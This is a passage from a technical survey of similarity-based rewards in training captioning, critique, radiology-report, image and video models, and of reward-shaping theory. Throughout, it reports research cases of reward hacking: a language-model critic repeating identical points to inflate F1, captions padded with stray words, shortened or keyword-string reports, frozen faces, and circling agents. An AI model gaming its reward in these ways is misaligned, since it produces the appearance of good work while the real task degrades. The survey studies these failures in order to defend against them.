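Liu and colleagues added CIDEr to SPICE with equal weight to get readable captions, and called the sum SPIDEr. Rambling lowers the CIDEr part of the reward because it adds n-grams that the references lack. SPICE cannot exceed 1, while CIDEr averages about 1 for these models and can go much higher, so CIDEr probably had more influence than the equal weights suggest.

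They compared SPIDEr with a weighted mix of the standard metrics (BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE-L).

| Training | CIDEr-D | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word only | 0.947 | 0.251 | 0.531 | 0.294 |
| CIDEr | 0.995 | 0.249 | 0.548 | 0.333 |
| Mix of standard metrics | 1.013 | 0.257 | 0.550 | 0.332 |
| SPIDEr | 1.000 | 0.251 | 0.544 | 0.322 |

Three people rated each caption as bad, okay, good or excellent, and the majority decided. On 492 images, 38% of the captions from the model trained only to predict the next word were "not bad", meaning okay or better. Both reward-trained models did better. SPIDEr beat the mix by 4 percentage points, or about 20 images, although the mix had scored higher on all the standard metrics. A sign test on the ratings gave a p-value of 0.014. Of 505 human captions for other images, 87% were "not bad", so all three models did far worse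 than people.

The study shows that the model with the lower metric scores can be the better one. It gives weaker evidence that matching facts made the difference, because SPIDEr adds SPICE to the reward but also drops BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L, and the raters saw no captions from the model trained on CIDEr alone. Liu and colleagues also left out the SPICE-only model because they considered its captions too poor.

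### Critiques rewarded for making the same points as people

Repetition also appeared when a language model did the matching. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) trains models to critique two answers to a prompt and choose the better one. Rewarding only the choice gives a noisy signal, because a model that guesses is right half the time. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique for 26% of its correct choices.

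The researchers therefore also rewarded critiques for resembling human ones. A language model extracted the points from each critique and its human counterpart and compared them. To choose between precision, recall and F1, they labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and counted how often each measure matched their labels. With the strongest scoring model, recall over all points did best, matching 46 of the 49. F1 over only the core points, excluding minor complaints, matched 45, and F1 over all points matched 42.

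When Wang and colleagues trained on recall, the model learned to write too many points, and its benchmark results fell even as the reward rose. On the hand-labelled critiques, recall beat F1 over core points by a single critique. Those critiques came from models that were not rewarded for padding, so the comparison could hardly have revealed this flaw.

They switched to F1 over core points and a cheaper scoring model. The full reward is

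- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the model chooses the wrong answer
- 1 if it chooses the right answer
- 1 + λ if it chooses the right answer and the critique's F1 is above 0.5

where λ is a number between 0 and 1.

In long training runs, the model began exploiting the reward in a new way, by repeating identical points. Its outputs became very long, and its choices got worse even as the reward for critiques kept rising. For example, if the human and the model each make four points and two of them match, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5, which is just too low for the bonus. If the model then repeats one of the matching points six more times and the scorer counts every copy, precision rises to 8/10 and F1 to 0.62. The model gets the bonus without adding any new points.

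Wang and colleagues fixed this by instructing the scoring model to check first whether a critique repeats the same arguments. Merging duplicates before counting would have the same effect if the program also recognised reworded copies. SPICE already merges duplicates, which removes the gain from repetition but doesn't penalise it.

With these precautions, a model with 7 billion parameters trained with the critique reward chose the better answer 63.4% of the time on average across seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for a model trained without the reward. (The paper reports the first average as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) Giving the bonus even for wrong choices lowered the average to 62.8%, and progress stalled late in training.

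The researchers had human critiques for only about 36,000 of their 164,000 training examples, so they trained a second network to predict the reward for the rest. If they left this network unchanged, it became less accurate during training because the policy's critiques grew less like those the network had learned from. Retraining the network alongside the policy kept it accurate.

### Radiology reports trained on RadGraph

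This kind of reward suits radiology reports, because their value depends largely on which findings they state and where they place them. In *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022) trained a model to describe chest X-rays. They built the reward on RadGraph, a set of 500 reports in which radiologists had marked body parts, observations and the links between them. A network trained on these reports turns a new report into a graph. It labels each observation as present, absent or uncertain, and links an effusion, for example, to its location.

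They tried three matching rules and computed F1 under each. They checked the results with CheXbert, a network that identifies which conditions a report mentions. The table gives the CheXbert F1 for five common conditions.

| What has to match | CheXbert F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word training only | 44.8 | 10.5 |
| The word and its label | 59.4 | 11.4 |
| Also whether the word has any link | 62.2 | 11.4 |
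| Also the type of link and the linked word | 51.4 | 11.6 |

The reward did not include CheXbert, so the rise in CheXbert F1 is good evidence that the reports became more accurate. Two radiologists also preferred the model trained with the middle rule, on average, to an earlier model trained on a different factual reward. The strictest rule gave the smallest gain in CheXbert F1. Only 20.4% of the links its model generated were correct, compared with 38.7% under the middle rule's looser standard. Delbrouck and colleagues suspect that the strict rule penalized the model too much for links that were partly right.

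The training objective for all these models gave RadGraph and BERTScore equal weight, and next-word training a weight of 1%. The researchers warn that a reward based only on entities and relations encourages a model to abandon grammar, and give this example: "left lower right base uper opacities pleural cardiopulmonary cardiopulmonary atelectasis".

The mixed reward prevented such reports, but the model still distorted its reports in other ways. Before reward training, it recovered 3% of the findings that the reference reports described as uncertain. Afterwards it recovered none, and it turned 30% of the words marked uncertain into definite statements of presence or absence. Uncertain findings are rare in the data, so ignoring them lowers the reward only slightly, but "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" can lead a doctor to different decisions. The model also named 20% more body parts than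 the human reports. RadGraph gives every body part the same label, so there are fewer ways to get a body part wrong than a finding.

In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained on RadGraph F1 alone. They applied GRPO to an 8-billion-parameter model and compared four rewards. RadCliQ combines RadGraph F1 with CheXbert, BERTScore and BLEU. They used GREEN, a language model that identifies matching findings and serious errors, only for evaluation.

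| Reward | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadGraph F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 93 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 209 |

Training on RadGraph F1 cut the reports to less than half their length. It raised RadGraph F1 by 1.1 points and worsened every other measure. The other three rewards all raised RadGraph F1 by more than that, including GLEU, which only counts shared runs of words.

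The matching rule may be part of the reason. Gundersen and colleagues trained on the "complete" version of RadGraph F1, which corresponds to the strictest rule in the earlier table, and evaluated with the looser "partial" version. At an F1 of 0.20, adding a fact raises the expected score if it has more than a 10% chance of matching, so F1 itself doesn't favor such short reports. But under the strict rule, perhaps only a few stock findings are that likely to match. The training method can't be the whole explanation, since the other rewards kept reports much closer to their original length.

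Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026), in *REVA-PO*, found the opposite problem with RadGraph F1, which could score incoherent strings of common medical terms higher than readable, more useful reports. Training on RadGraph F1 improved that score, but the model did clearly worse on other measures than one trained on BLEU. Guarding only against padding would therefore miss the shrinking reports that Gundersen's group saw, and a minimum length would not prevent strings of keywords.

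Guo and colleagues also tried rewarding agreement on a fixed list of conditions, but the scores varied so much between samples that training collapsed early, so they used BLEU instead. To check whether BLEU favored clinically better reports, they sampled four reports for each of 2,130 X-rays. BLEU and the condition-based score picked the same report as best in 61.9% of cases before training and 78.2% after it, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Some of the increase may come from the samples becoming more alike, because identical reports tie on both scores. They still used RadGraph F1, together with text metrics, to decide which version of the model to keep. Choosing among a few saved versions gives far less opportunity for gaming than training on the metric does.

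Newer systems use fact matching as one reward among several. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, combined RadGraph F1 with a reward for looking at the right regions of the X-ray and two rewards based on CheXbert, one for the reasoning and one for the report. RadGraph F1 rose from 0.236 to 0.271, and GREEN, which was not part of the reward, rose from 0.320 to 0.360. Experts who didn't know which model wrote each report rated the system's reports as competitive with those of leading models. Because the system was trained with all four rewards at once, it is unclear from the results how much RadGraph contributed.

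*RadAgent* (2026) describes an agent that interprets chest CT scans. A language model extracts the abnormal findings from the agent's report and from the reference, and the F1 between the two sets forms part of the reward. Other parts come from a text classifier and from terms that reward good use of tools. Matching only abnormal findings removes the credit that a model can earn under RadGraph for stock phrases such as "no pneumothorax". However, F1 is undefined when neither report contains an abnormal finding, so the designer has to decide separately what a correct report on a healthy patient should earn.

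### Boxes, scene graphs and reasoning paths

If a model outputs boxes or a graph directly, the reward needs no parser for free text, and the model can game it only by exploiting the matching rule or gaps in the reference. Gundersen and colleagues also trained models to draw boxes around body parts and abnormalities. Their reward pairs each predicted box with at most one reference box and gives credit in proportion to the overlap. Any predicted or reference box left unpaired counts as an error, so drawing a correct box twice lowers the score.

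They evaluated the models with a different measure, which counts a box as correct only if its overlap with the reference exceeds a threshold. For abnormalities, the score of a model already trained on X-rays rose from 44.2 to 45.9. A general-purpose model improved from 5.1 to 36.0.

A model that turns photographs into scene graphs could earn a similar reward for each correct relation, such as (girl, on top of, court). Annotators seldom mark every relation in a photograph, so precision would penalise true relations they left out. Recall avoids this problem but encourages the model to list extra relations unless the designer fixes the number per image.

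A designer can also compare a model's reasoning with a path through a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities. Suppose the model has to name the country where a film's director was born. The reference path leads from the film to its director, then to a city, then to a country. If the reward only checks whether the reasoning mentions these names, the model can earn it with an unconnected list of them, much like the strings of medical terms.

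Checking each link is safer, but the model can still guess the answer first and state the links afterwards. A valid path that differs from the reference would earn nothing, so the designer should accept several paths where the graph contains them. Wang and colleagues' rule for critiques would also help. If only correct answers can earn the reasoning bonus, a well-matched path can't make up for a wrong answer.

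## Rewarding image–text similarity in captions and generated images

A caption can be scored by its similarity to the photograph it describes, and a generated image by its similarity to the prompt. Both uses need a network that compares text with images, usually CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Captioning models trained on CLIP similarity alone wrote captions full of stray words. Image and video generators trained on various rewards produced garish colors, doubled limbs and frozen faces, though several of those rewards were preference models or object detectors rather than similarity metrics.

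### What CLIP learns and what CLIPScore measures

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into an embedding and one that turns a text into an embedding of the same length. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), OpenAI trained them on 400 million images with their captions from the web. Each training step takes a batch of N images and N captions and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. It then raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N wrong ones. For an image with embedding vᵢ, whose own caption has embedding cᵢ, the loss is

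−log [ exp(t · cos(vᵢ, cᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(t · cos(vᵢ, cⱼ)) ]

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch and t is a scaling factor. A matching loss compares each caption with all the images. This is called contrastive training, because the networks only have to tell the right partner from the wrong ones in the batch.

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the trained model into a metric for captions. If v is the embedding of the photograph and c that of the caption,

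CLIPScore = 2.5 · max(cos(v, c), 0)

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine similarity between the image and caption embeddings by 2.5 and sets negative values to 0. "CLIPScore: A Reference-free Evaluation Metric for Image Captioning" reports cosines from about 0 to 0.4, which the multiplication stretches to roughly 0 to 1. It reports no negative cosines, so the floor at 0 hardly matters. The factor of 2.5 makes no difference under GRPO. Researchers call CLIPScore "reference-free" because it needs no human captions, but it still rewards similarity to a reference, which is the photograph.

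CLIPScore does well on the usual test, agreement with human ratings. On about 17,000 expert judgments of captions, its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.512, compared with 0.449 for SPICE and 0.439 for CIDEr, which both used human captions as references. Hessel's group also tested captions with one wrong noun, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". CLIPScore was higher for the correct caption in 87.2% of cases. CIDEr was higher for the correct caption in 82.5% of cases with one reference and 90.6% with four. As with other metrics, such agreement does little to predict what happens when a model trains on the score.

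### Why contrastive training neglects grammar and structure

Suppose a batch contains a photograph of a horse eating grass and 1,000 captions. The true caption has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the photograph, and each of the others has 0.15. With a scaling factor of 100, the loss is 0.0003, which leaves almost nothing to learn. The words "horse" and "grass" may be enough to reach this loss, because the other captions are about kitchens, buses and tennis players. If the batch also contained "the grass is eating the horse", and the text network ignored word order, the loss would rise to 0.69. But people rarely post such captions, so ignoring word order adds very little to the average loss.

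The same reasoning applies to grammar and to the fine structure of images. A batch doesn't normally contain a garbled copy of the right caption. Captions also rarely mention that a hand has five fingers or that a racket is round, and a wrong caption in the batch is unlikely to differ from the right one only on such a point.

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument and tests it. For each of 1,000 photographs, CLIP ranked all the captions in the collection. It put a correct caption first 78.4% of the time, and 58.7% of the time after the words of every caption were shuffled. On a larger collection, cutting each photograph into nine pieces and rearranging them lowered the success rate from 50.3% to 28.4%. Shuffling clearly reduced CLIP's accuracy, but by far less than it would have if CLIP depended on sentence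 structure or on the layout of the scene.

CLIP did worse on direct tests of relations. Given a photograph and two captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", it scored the right one higher in 59% of nearly 24,000 cases, where guessing would get 50%. For "to the left of", it was right 49% of the time. Yuksekgonul's group then continued CLIP's training with scrambled captions and very similar photographs in each batch. This raised overall accuracy to 80%, compared with 64% after ordinary further training. However, accuracy on "to the left of" only reached 50%, and accuracy on "behind" fell from 56% to 29%. Harder batches can fix some of CLIP's weaknesses, but a designer has to check each weakness separately.

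### Captions trained on CLIPScore

A caption model trained on CIDEr learns to mention what most people would mention. Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) wanted captions that describe what is distinctive about a photograph, so in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* they replaced CIDEr with CLIPScore. They started from a model trained on human captions and used the same training method as Rennie and colleagues.

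| Reward | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Caption retrieves its own photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5% |
| CIDEr and CLIPScore | 124.6 | 0.772 | 24.4% |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8% |

Training a captioning model on CLIPScore alone raised its CLIPScore from 0.758 to 0.860 and cut its CIDEr to a tenth of its former value. One of the resulting captions describes rows of planes outside an airport window and ends with "terminal window motion position area motionn". Another, of cyclists in a city street, mentions a red brick building and then ends with "motion stance p". CLIPScore has no length penalty, and any word that moves the caption's embedding closer to the photograph's raises the reward, whether or not it fits the sentence.

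The fall in CIDEr somewhat exaggerates the damage, although nonsense such as "motion position area" is a real fault. The airport caption has 20 words and its references have about ten. At that difference, the length factor in the usual version of CIDEr is 0.25, so length alone could account for a fourfold drop. Cho and colleagues also point out that their captions mention correct details that none of the references contain, such as a blue sign on a restaurant, which CIDEr does not reward.

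To remedy this, they added a grammar score to the reward. They trained CLIP's text network, with a small extra network on top, to estimate the probability g that a caption is grammatical. The training data were human captions and copies corrupted by randomly repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words. The new reward was 2 · CLIPScore + g. CIDEr recovered to 71.0, and the airport caption became "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal".

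Human raters compared these captions with those of other models on 50 images, with ten raters for each criterion. Overall, they preferred captions from the model trained on CLIPScore and grammar to those from the CIDEr-trained model by 51.0% to 30.8%, with the rest tied. The margin over the model trained only on human captions was much smaller, 49.0% to 41.8%, and could be chance with so few images. The reward-trained captions beat that model's by 57.2% to 36.8% on objects' attributes but were nearly tied with them on relations between objects, at 44.6% to 44.2%, which fits what is known about CLIP. The raters did not see captions from the model trained on CLIPScore alone.

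For the retrieval results in the last column, a program uses each caption to search the test photographs and records whether the right one comes first. Human captions succeeded 29.5% of the time, far less often than the captions with stray words. These results aren't independent support, because the search ran on CLIP ViT-B/32, the version of CLIP behind CLIPScore, and so measures much the same thing that the training rewarded. A held-out metric would need a model that shares neither CLIP's weights nor its training method.

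Cho's group also collected phrases from people about the background, objects and relations in 1,000 images and measured the share of those words that appeared in each model's captions (recall). This check does not depend on CLIP. For backgrounds, recall was 13.1% after training on CIDEr and 21.8% after training on CLIPScore and grammar, which suggests that the extra detail is real. But recall does not penalise padding, and the captions with stray words still reached 20.8%.

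### Training a reward on captions that gamed it

In *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024) introduced Self-Cap, a method that uses captions that game similarity metrics to train a better reward. They first trained captioning models on CLIPScore and on PAC-S, a related metric that follows human ratings more closely. This produced two bad captions with high scores for each photograph. They then continued CLIP's contrastive training with these captions added to the batch as wrong answers, so N images were compared with 3N texts. Finally, they trained a new captioning model with the corrected similarity score as its reward.

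| Reward | CIDEr | Repeated words per caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112.4 | 1.5 |
| CIDEr | 129.0 | 1.4 |
| CLIPScore | 1.1 | 11.2 |
| PAC-S | 40.7 | 5.1 |
| Self-Cap | 81.4 | 2.6 |

Plain CLIPScore did even more harm here than in the 2022 experiments, and within a few training steps. Closer agreement with human ratings did not make PAC-S safe to train on either. A model trained on it described a flock of sheep with a lamb "in the background of the background area area of a country".

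Gamed captions were more useful than artificial errors for training CLIP. When Moratelli and colleagues made the incorrect captions by repeating, deleting, swapping and replacing words in human captions, the final model's CIDEr reached only 41.2. It reached 81.4 with gamed captions alone and 60.4 with both kinds. Randomly damaged captions apparently don't much resemble those a model writes when it is optimized for the score.

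Self-Cap has a smaller lead over Cho's grammar term, which was also trained on handmade errors. With a similar image network (ResNet-50), Self-Cap reached a CIDEr score of 72.0, compared with 71.0 for Cho's term. Handmade errors may work better for training a separate grammar score, as in Cho's reward, than for training a single similarity score that covers both grammar and content.

The evidence for Self-Cap also comes from automatic metrics. Searching with its captions retrieved the matching photograph 47.1% of the time, up from 24.8% before reward training, but the search again used CLIP ViT-B/32, the model that Moratelli's group had adapted to make the reward. The group also corrected the reward only once. Longer training could produce new captions that the corrected reward scores too highly. The designer would then have to collect these and retrain the reward model, as Li and colleagues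 did repeatedly with theirs for subtitles.

### One nonsense text that fits every photograph

The captions that gamed CLIPScore described the right photograph, but Deguchi and colleagues showed that a text can score highly without doing so. They looked for a single text whose embedding lies close to the mean direction of many image embeddings. For CLIP ViT-B/32, the text they found begins "today color photo" and continues with word fragments, punctuation and a stray symbol. Used as the caption for every photograph in the MSCOCO test set, it averaged a CLIPScore of 0.842, compared with 0.759 for human captions.

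They repeated this for ten CLIP-type models, finding a separate nonsense text for each. On MSCOCO, the nonsense text scored higher than the human captions for all ten. They had tuned the texts on other MSCOCO photographs, so the fairer test is nocaps, a collection that includes many kinds of object missing from MSCOCO. On nocaps, the nonsense text scored higher for five of the ten models, including ViT-B/32, where it scored 0.814 and the human captions scored 0.758.

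In a retrieval test of five models, adding the nonsense text to the pool of captions reduced the strongest model's accuracy more than the weakest's. The weakest, CLIP ViT-B/32, ranked a correct caption first for 50.5% of MSCOCO photographs without the nonsense text and 44.2% with it. The strongest, a much larger model from Apple, fell from 70.4% to 41.1%, below the smaller model. On the Apple model, the nonsense text had a CLIPScore of 1.023, compared with 0.837 for human captions.

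The captions from Cho's CLIPScore-trained model averaged 0.860 on the MSCOCO test set, slightly more than the nonsense text's 0.842 with the same version of CLIP. A captioning model can therefore score at least as well by describing the photograph and adding stray words as by giving every image the same nonsense text, and it can learn the first behavior in small steps. For a designer, the nonsense text mainly shows that a CLIPScore above the human average doesn't mean a caption has anything to do with its image, so such a score can't serve as a threshold for accepting outputs or stopping a run.

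### What rewards did to generated images

For a text-to-image model, the prompt is the reference and the image is the output. Developers have used many rewards in this setting, and papers often discuss them together although they measure different things.

| Reward | How it scores an image | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Cosine between the embeddings of prompt and image | Similarity |
| HPS, PickScore | CLIP, retrained on people's choices between images | Preference model |
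| ImageReward | BLIP, another image–text network, retrained on people's preferences | Preference model |
| Aesthetic Score | A small network on top of CLIP's image embedding | Quality model |
| Grounding DINO | An object detector looks for the objects in the prompt | Object matching |
| ORM | A language model that can see images judges whether the image fits the prompt | Trained judge |

HPS and PickScore still take a prompt and an image, but retraining has changed what they reward. An image that people find attractive can score higher than one that matches the prompt more closely. Object matching is closer to measuring fact overlap, because it checks whether the image contains the objects named in the prompt.

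Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro on three rewards separately: HPS, a CLIP-based preference model, and Grounding DINO and ORM, which check images against the prompt's content. They also trained it on HPS and Grounding DINO together. They did not train on plain CLIP similarity, so their results are only indirect evidence about CLIPScore.

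Training on HPS produced images with vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colors that matched the prompt less well. The scores in this run began to collapse shortly after step 1,200 of the roughly 3,000 planned. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM produced plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle, which made the objects easy to detect. Those models scored higher on prompt content and lower on aesthetics and image quality.

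Under every reward, the images contained what Hong and colleagues call structural artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with the head of a bear. To test whether the rewards could detect these artifacts, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were made from the same prompt, but only one had artifacts. The researchers gave a reward 1 point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie, so guessing would average 0.50.

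| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS, ORM and Grounding DINO have similar accuracies but would affect training differently. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in most pairs, but when their scores differed, it was right in 46 of 59 cases. It missed most artifacts but seldom favored them. HPS always scored the two images differently and was right little more than half the time. In GRPO training, Grounding DINO would usually neither encourage nor discourage an artifact because of its many ties, whereas HPS would often reinforce one and Aesthetic Score would do so more often than not.

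The researchers added their own reward, ArtifactReward, for which they ask Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, whether the picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". An automatic procedure reworded the question, without retraining the model, until the answers best matched the labels on about 200 images.

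They then added ArtifactReward to each training run and had GPT-4o grade the results. The table gives the realism grades, from 0 to 1, for the versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
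| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

On the small model, every reward raised realism, and the grades for aesthetics and consistency with the prompt also rose. The images had artifacts, but by these grades they were better overall than before training. The clearest case of gaming is HPS on the larger model, Janus-Pro-7B, which was the better generator before training, so its grades had further to fall. Aesthetics rose from 0.553 to 0.653, while realism fell from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency from 0.434 to 0.416.

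Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave more realistic images than either reward alone at both model sizes, and consistency on the larger model rose to 0.478. But the colors stayed oversaturated, and the ArtifactReward score, which the researchers tracked in these runs but did not train on, did not rise meaningfully. A second reward can only remove faults that it penalises, and Grounding DINO penalises a missing bear but usually not a malformed one.

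ArtifactReward raised realism in every run but usually lowered aesthetics somewhat, as one would expect if it removed the exaggerated colors. The gain in realism is more credible because GPT-4o is a different model from the one behind the reward. But two language models may fail to detect the same faults, so human ratings of the trained models' images would be stronger evidence.

Some systems do include plain CLIP similarity. *AR-GRPO* (2025) combines it with an image-quality network, a language model's judgments, and HPS, and rounds the CLIP and HPS scores to three levels to make them harder to game. During training, the HPS and image-quality rewards rose clearly, while the CLIP reward stayed roughly level. A rising total reward in such a mix therefore does not mean that the images match their prompts better.

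### Writing the prompt into the picture

A generator could also raise image–text similarity by writing the prompt in the image. OpenAI found that CLIP learns to read text in images during its ordinary training. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) traces this to web captions that repeat words visible in the image, such as the title on a book cover. Reading those words is the easiest way to match such a caption to its image. An image that shows only the words "a red bicycle" might therefore earn much of the reward for a picture of a red bicycle.

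Hong's group do not mention prompts written into the image among the faults they saw, and their rewards are less likely to encourage this. Grounding DINO detects objects, and HPS was trained on human choices, and people presumably don't choose an image because it has the prompt written on it. The risk is greatest with plain CLIP similarity and a generator that already writes legible text. Developers can easily check for the problem by running text recognition on the samples and comparing how often words from the prompt appear before and after training. Prompts that ask for a sign or a label need to be checked separately, because there the words belong in the image.

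### Similarity to a reference image

Sometimes the user supplies a picture of a person, pet or product and asks for an image of that subject in a new scene. The reward then compares two images, without any text. For faces, developers usually compute the cosine between embeddings from ArcFace, a face-recognition network. For other subjects, they often use DINO, a network trained on images without captions (not the detector Grounding DINO). The easiest way to make two images similar is to copy one into the other, and models have learned this shortcut during training with both photographs and video.

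*Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is about models that turn a photograph of a person into a video. As the person moves, the face tends to drift until it looks like someone else. A reward for similarity to the starting photograph discourages drift, but it is highest when the face keeps the photograph's expression and angle throughout.

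Experiments on Wan 2.2, an open video model from Alibaba, used two safeguards against reward gaming. The first was a reward that compares each generated frame with every frame of a real video of the same person and averages the cosine similarities. The second was a KL penalty. The experiments measured gaming by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the face in each video looked unnaturally frozen.

| Training | Face similarity | Videos judged gamed |
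|---|---|---|
| None | 0.578 | 7% |
| Without the KL penalty | 0.754 | 58% |
| Without the pool of real frames | 0.739 | 52% |
| With both safeguards | 0.694 | 10% |

The best of the trained models has the lowest face similarity. Someone choosing between these runs by reward would have picked the version that froze more than half the faces.

Averaging over references is useful for faces, though it leads to a bland compromise for dinner recommendations. The reference frames show the same person from different angles and with different expressions, so they mostly have the person's identity in common, and copying a single frame no longer gives the highest average.

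With the KL penalty at a tenth of the chosen strength, 52% of the videos still counted as gamed, compared with 10% at the chosen strength. Ten times the chosen strength lowered the rate only to 9% and reduced face similarity to 0.637. Shen and colleagues also asked 96 volunteers to compare videos from the final model with those from the original. The volunteers judged that the final model preserved the person's identity better and that movement and visual quality were about the same.

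This training method may be easier to game than GRPO because it uses the reward's gradient. ArcFace is differentiable, so Shen's group passed its gradient directly into the last steps of the video generator to show how each frame should change to raise the score. Hong and colleagues mention a suspicion in earlier work that such methods are easier to game than training on sampled outputs. Images can also be hubs. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), Zhang, Suya and colleagues used gradients to alter one picture slightly so that a search system ranked it first for over 21,000 of 25,000 captions.

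The choice of embedding determines which details affect the similarity score. When Shen's group replaced ArcFace with CLIP's image network, face similarity fell from 0.694 to 0.610. This fits the idea that contrastive training on captions leaves out fine structure, although a test based on face recognition favors ArcFace. Face-recognition networks also have limits. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) warns that images with similar embeddings may not look alike to people, and that strangers may miss the subtle features that make a picture look like a particular person. Its evaluation therefore relies on judgments from the people pictured and others who know them.

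The same problem occurs with pets and objects. *PSR* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to place several subjects in one image. A detector cuts each subject out of the generated image and out of its reference picture, and the reward is the average DINO similarity between the matching cut-outs. Cutting out the subjects stops the model from earning credit for a similar background, but the paper reports that this reward, used alone, encourages the model to paste the subjects in unchanged. If the prompt asks for a dog in a chef's hat, the hat covers part of the dog and lowers the similarity, so the reward favors leaving it off. Adding rewards for following the prompt and for general image quality reduced the copying.

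Their benchmark measures subject consistency much as the reward does, using DINO to compare cut-outs. A gain on that measure therefore shows that training raised the score it optimized. The benchmark's separate ratings for prompt content and aesthetics are better evidence of whether the model is copying.

*DivRL* (2026) rewards similar visual features, compared only at points that correspond in meaning, such as the same eye in both images. It gives a separate reward when the overall structure of the images differs, so a pasted copy earns the first reward but not the second. Measuring structure at a very fine resolution left unnatural textures in the images.

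Another option is to drop the comparison with a single picture. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) uses DINO's features in an adversarial reward, in which a second network learns to tell good reference images from generated ones and the generator earns reward for images that pass as references. Copying one picture therefore has no special advantage. Training with this reward raised Stable Diffusion 3's score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain what the prompt asks for, from 0.61 to 0.69. But the reward measures whether an image resembles the reference set as a whole, so it can't replace a face or subject comparison when the user wants one particular person or dog.

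## Paying for closeness at every step: what shaping theory allows

An agent that acts over time, such as a robot, can receive a similarity reward after every step. A program compares the new state of the world with the goal, for instance by measuring a distance or by using CLIP on a camera image, and gives more reward the closer they are. The agent then gets feedback long before it first reaches the goal. But the rewards add up, so staying near the goal, or approaching it repeatedly, may yield more reward than reaching it. Adding such intermediate rewards is called reward shaping, and a theorem from 1999 shows how to do it without changing which policy is best.

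### A bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

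*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes these circles as close to the goal, but Randløv and Alstrøm themselves place them around the starting point, so the agent could exploit the reward without getting anywhere near the goal. The 2024 paper also describes a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a row of four positions with the goal beyond the last one. Each step along the row gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The pair gives a net reward of 1, so an agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating it forever. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every step back, the pair gives 2 − 4 = −2, the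 same as with no extra reward.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be its similarity to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. By the theorem, adding F leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses.

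The proof is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted extra rewards are

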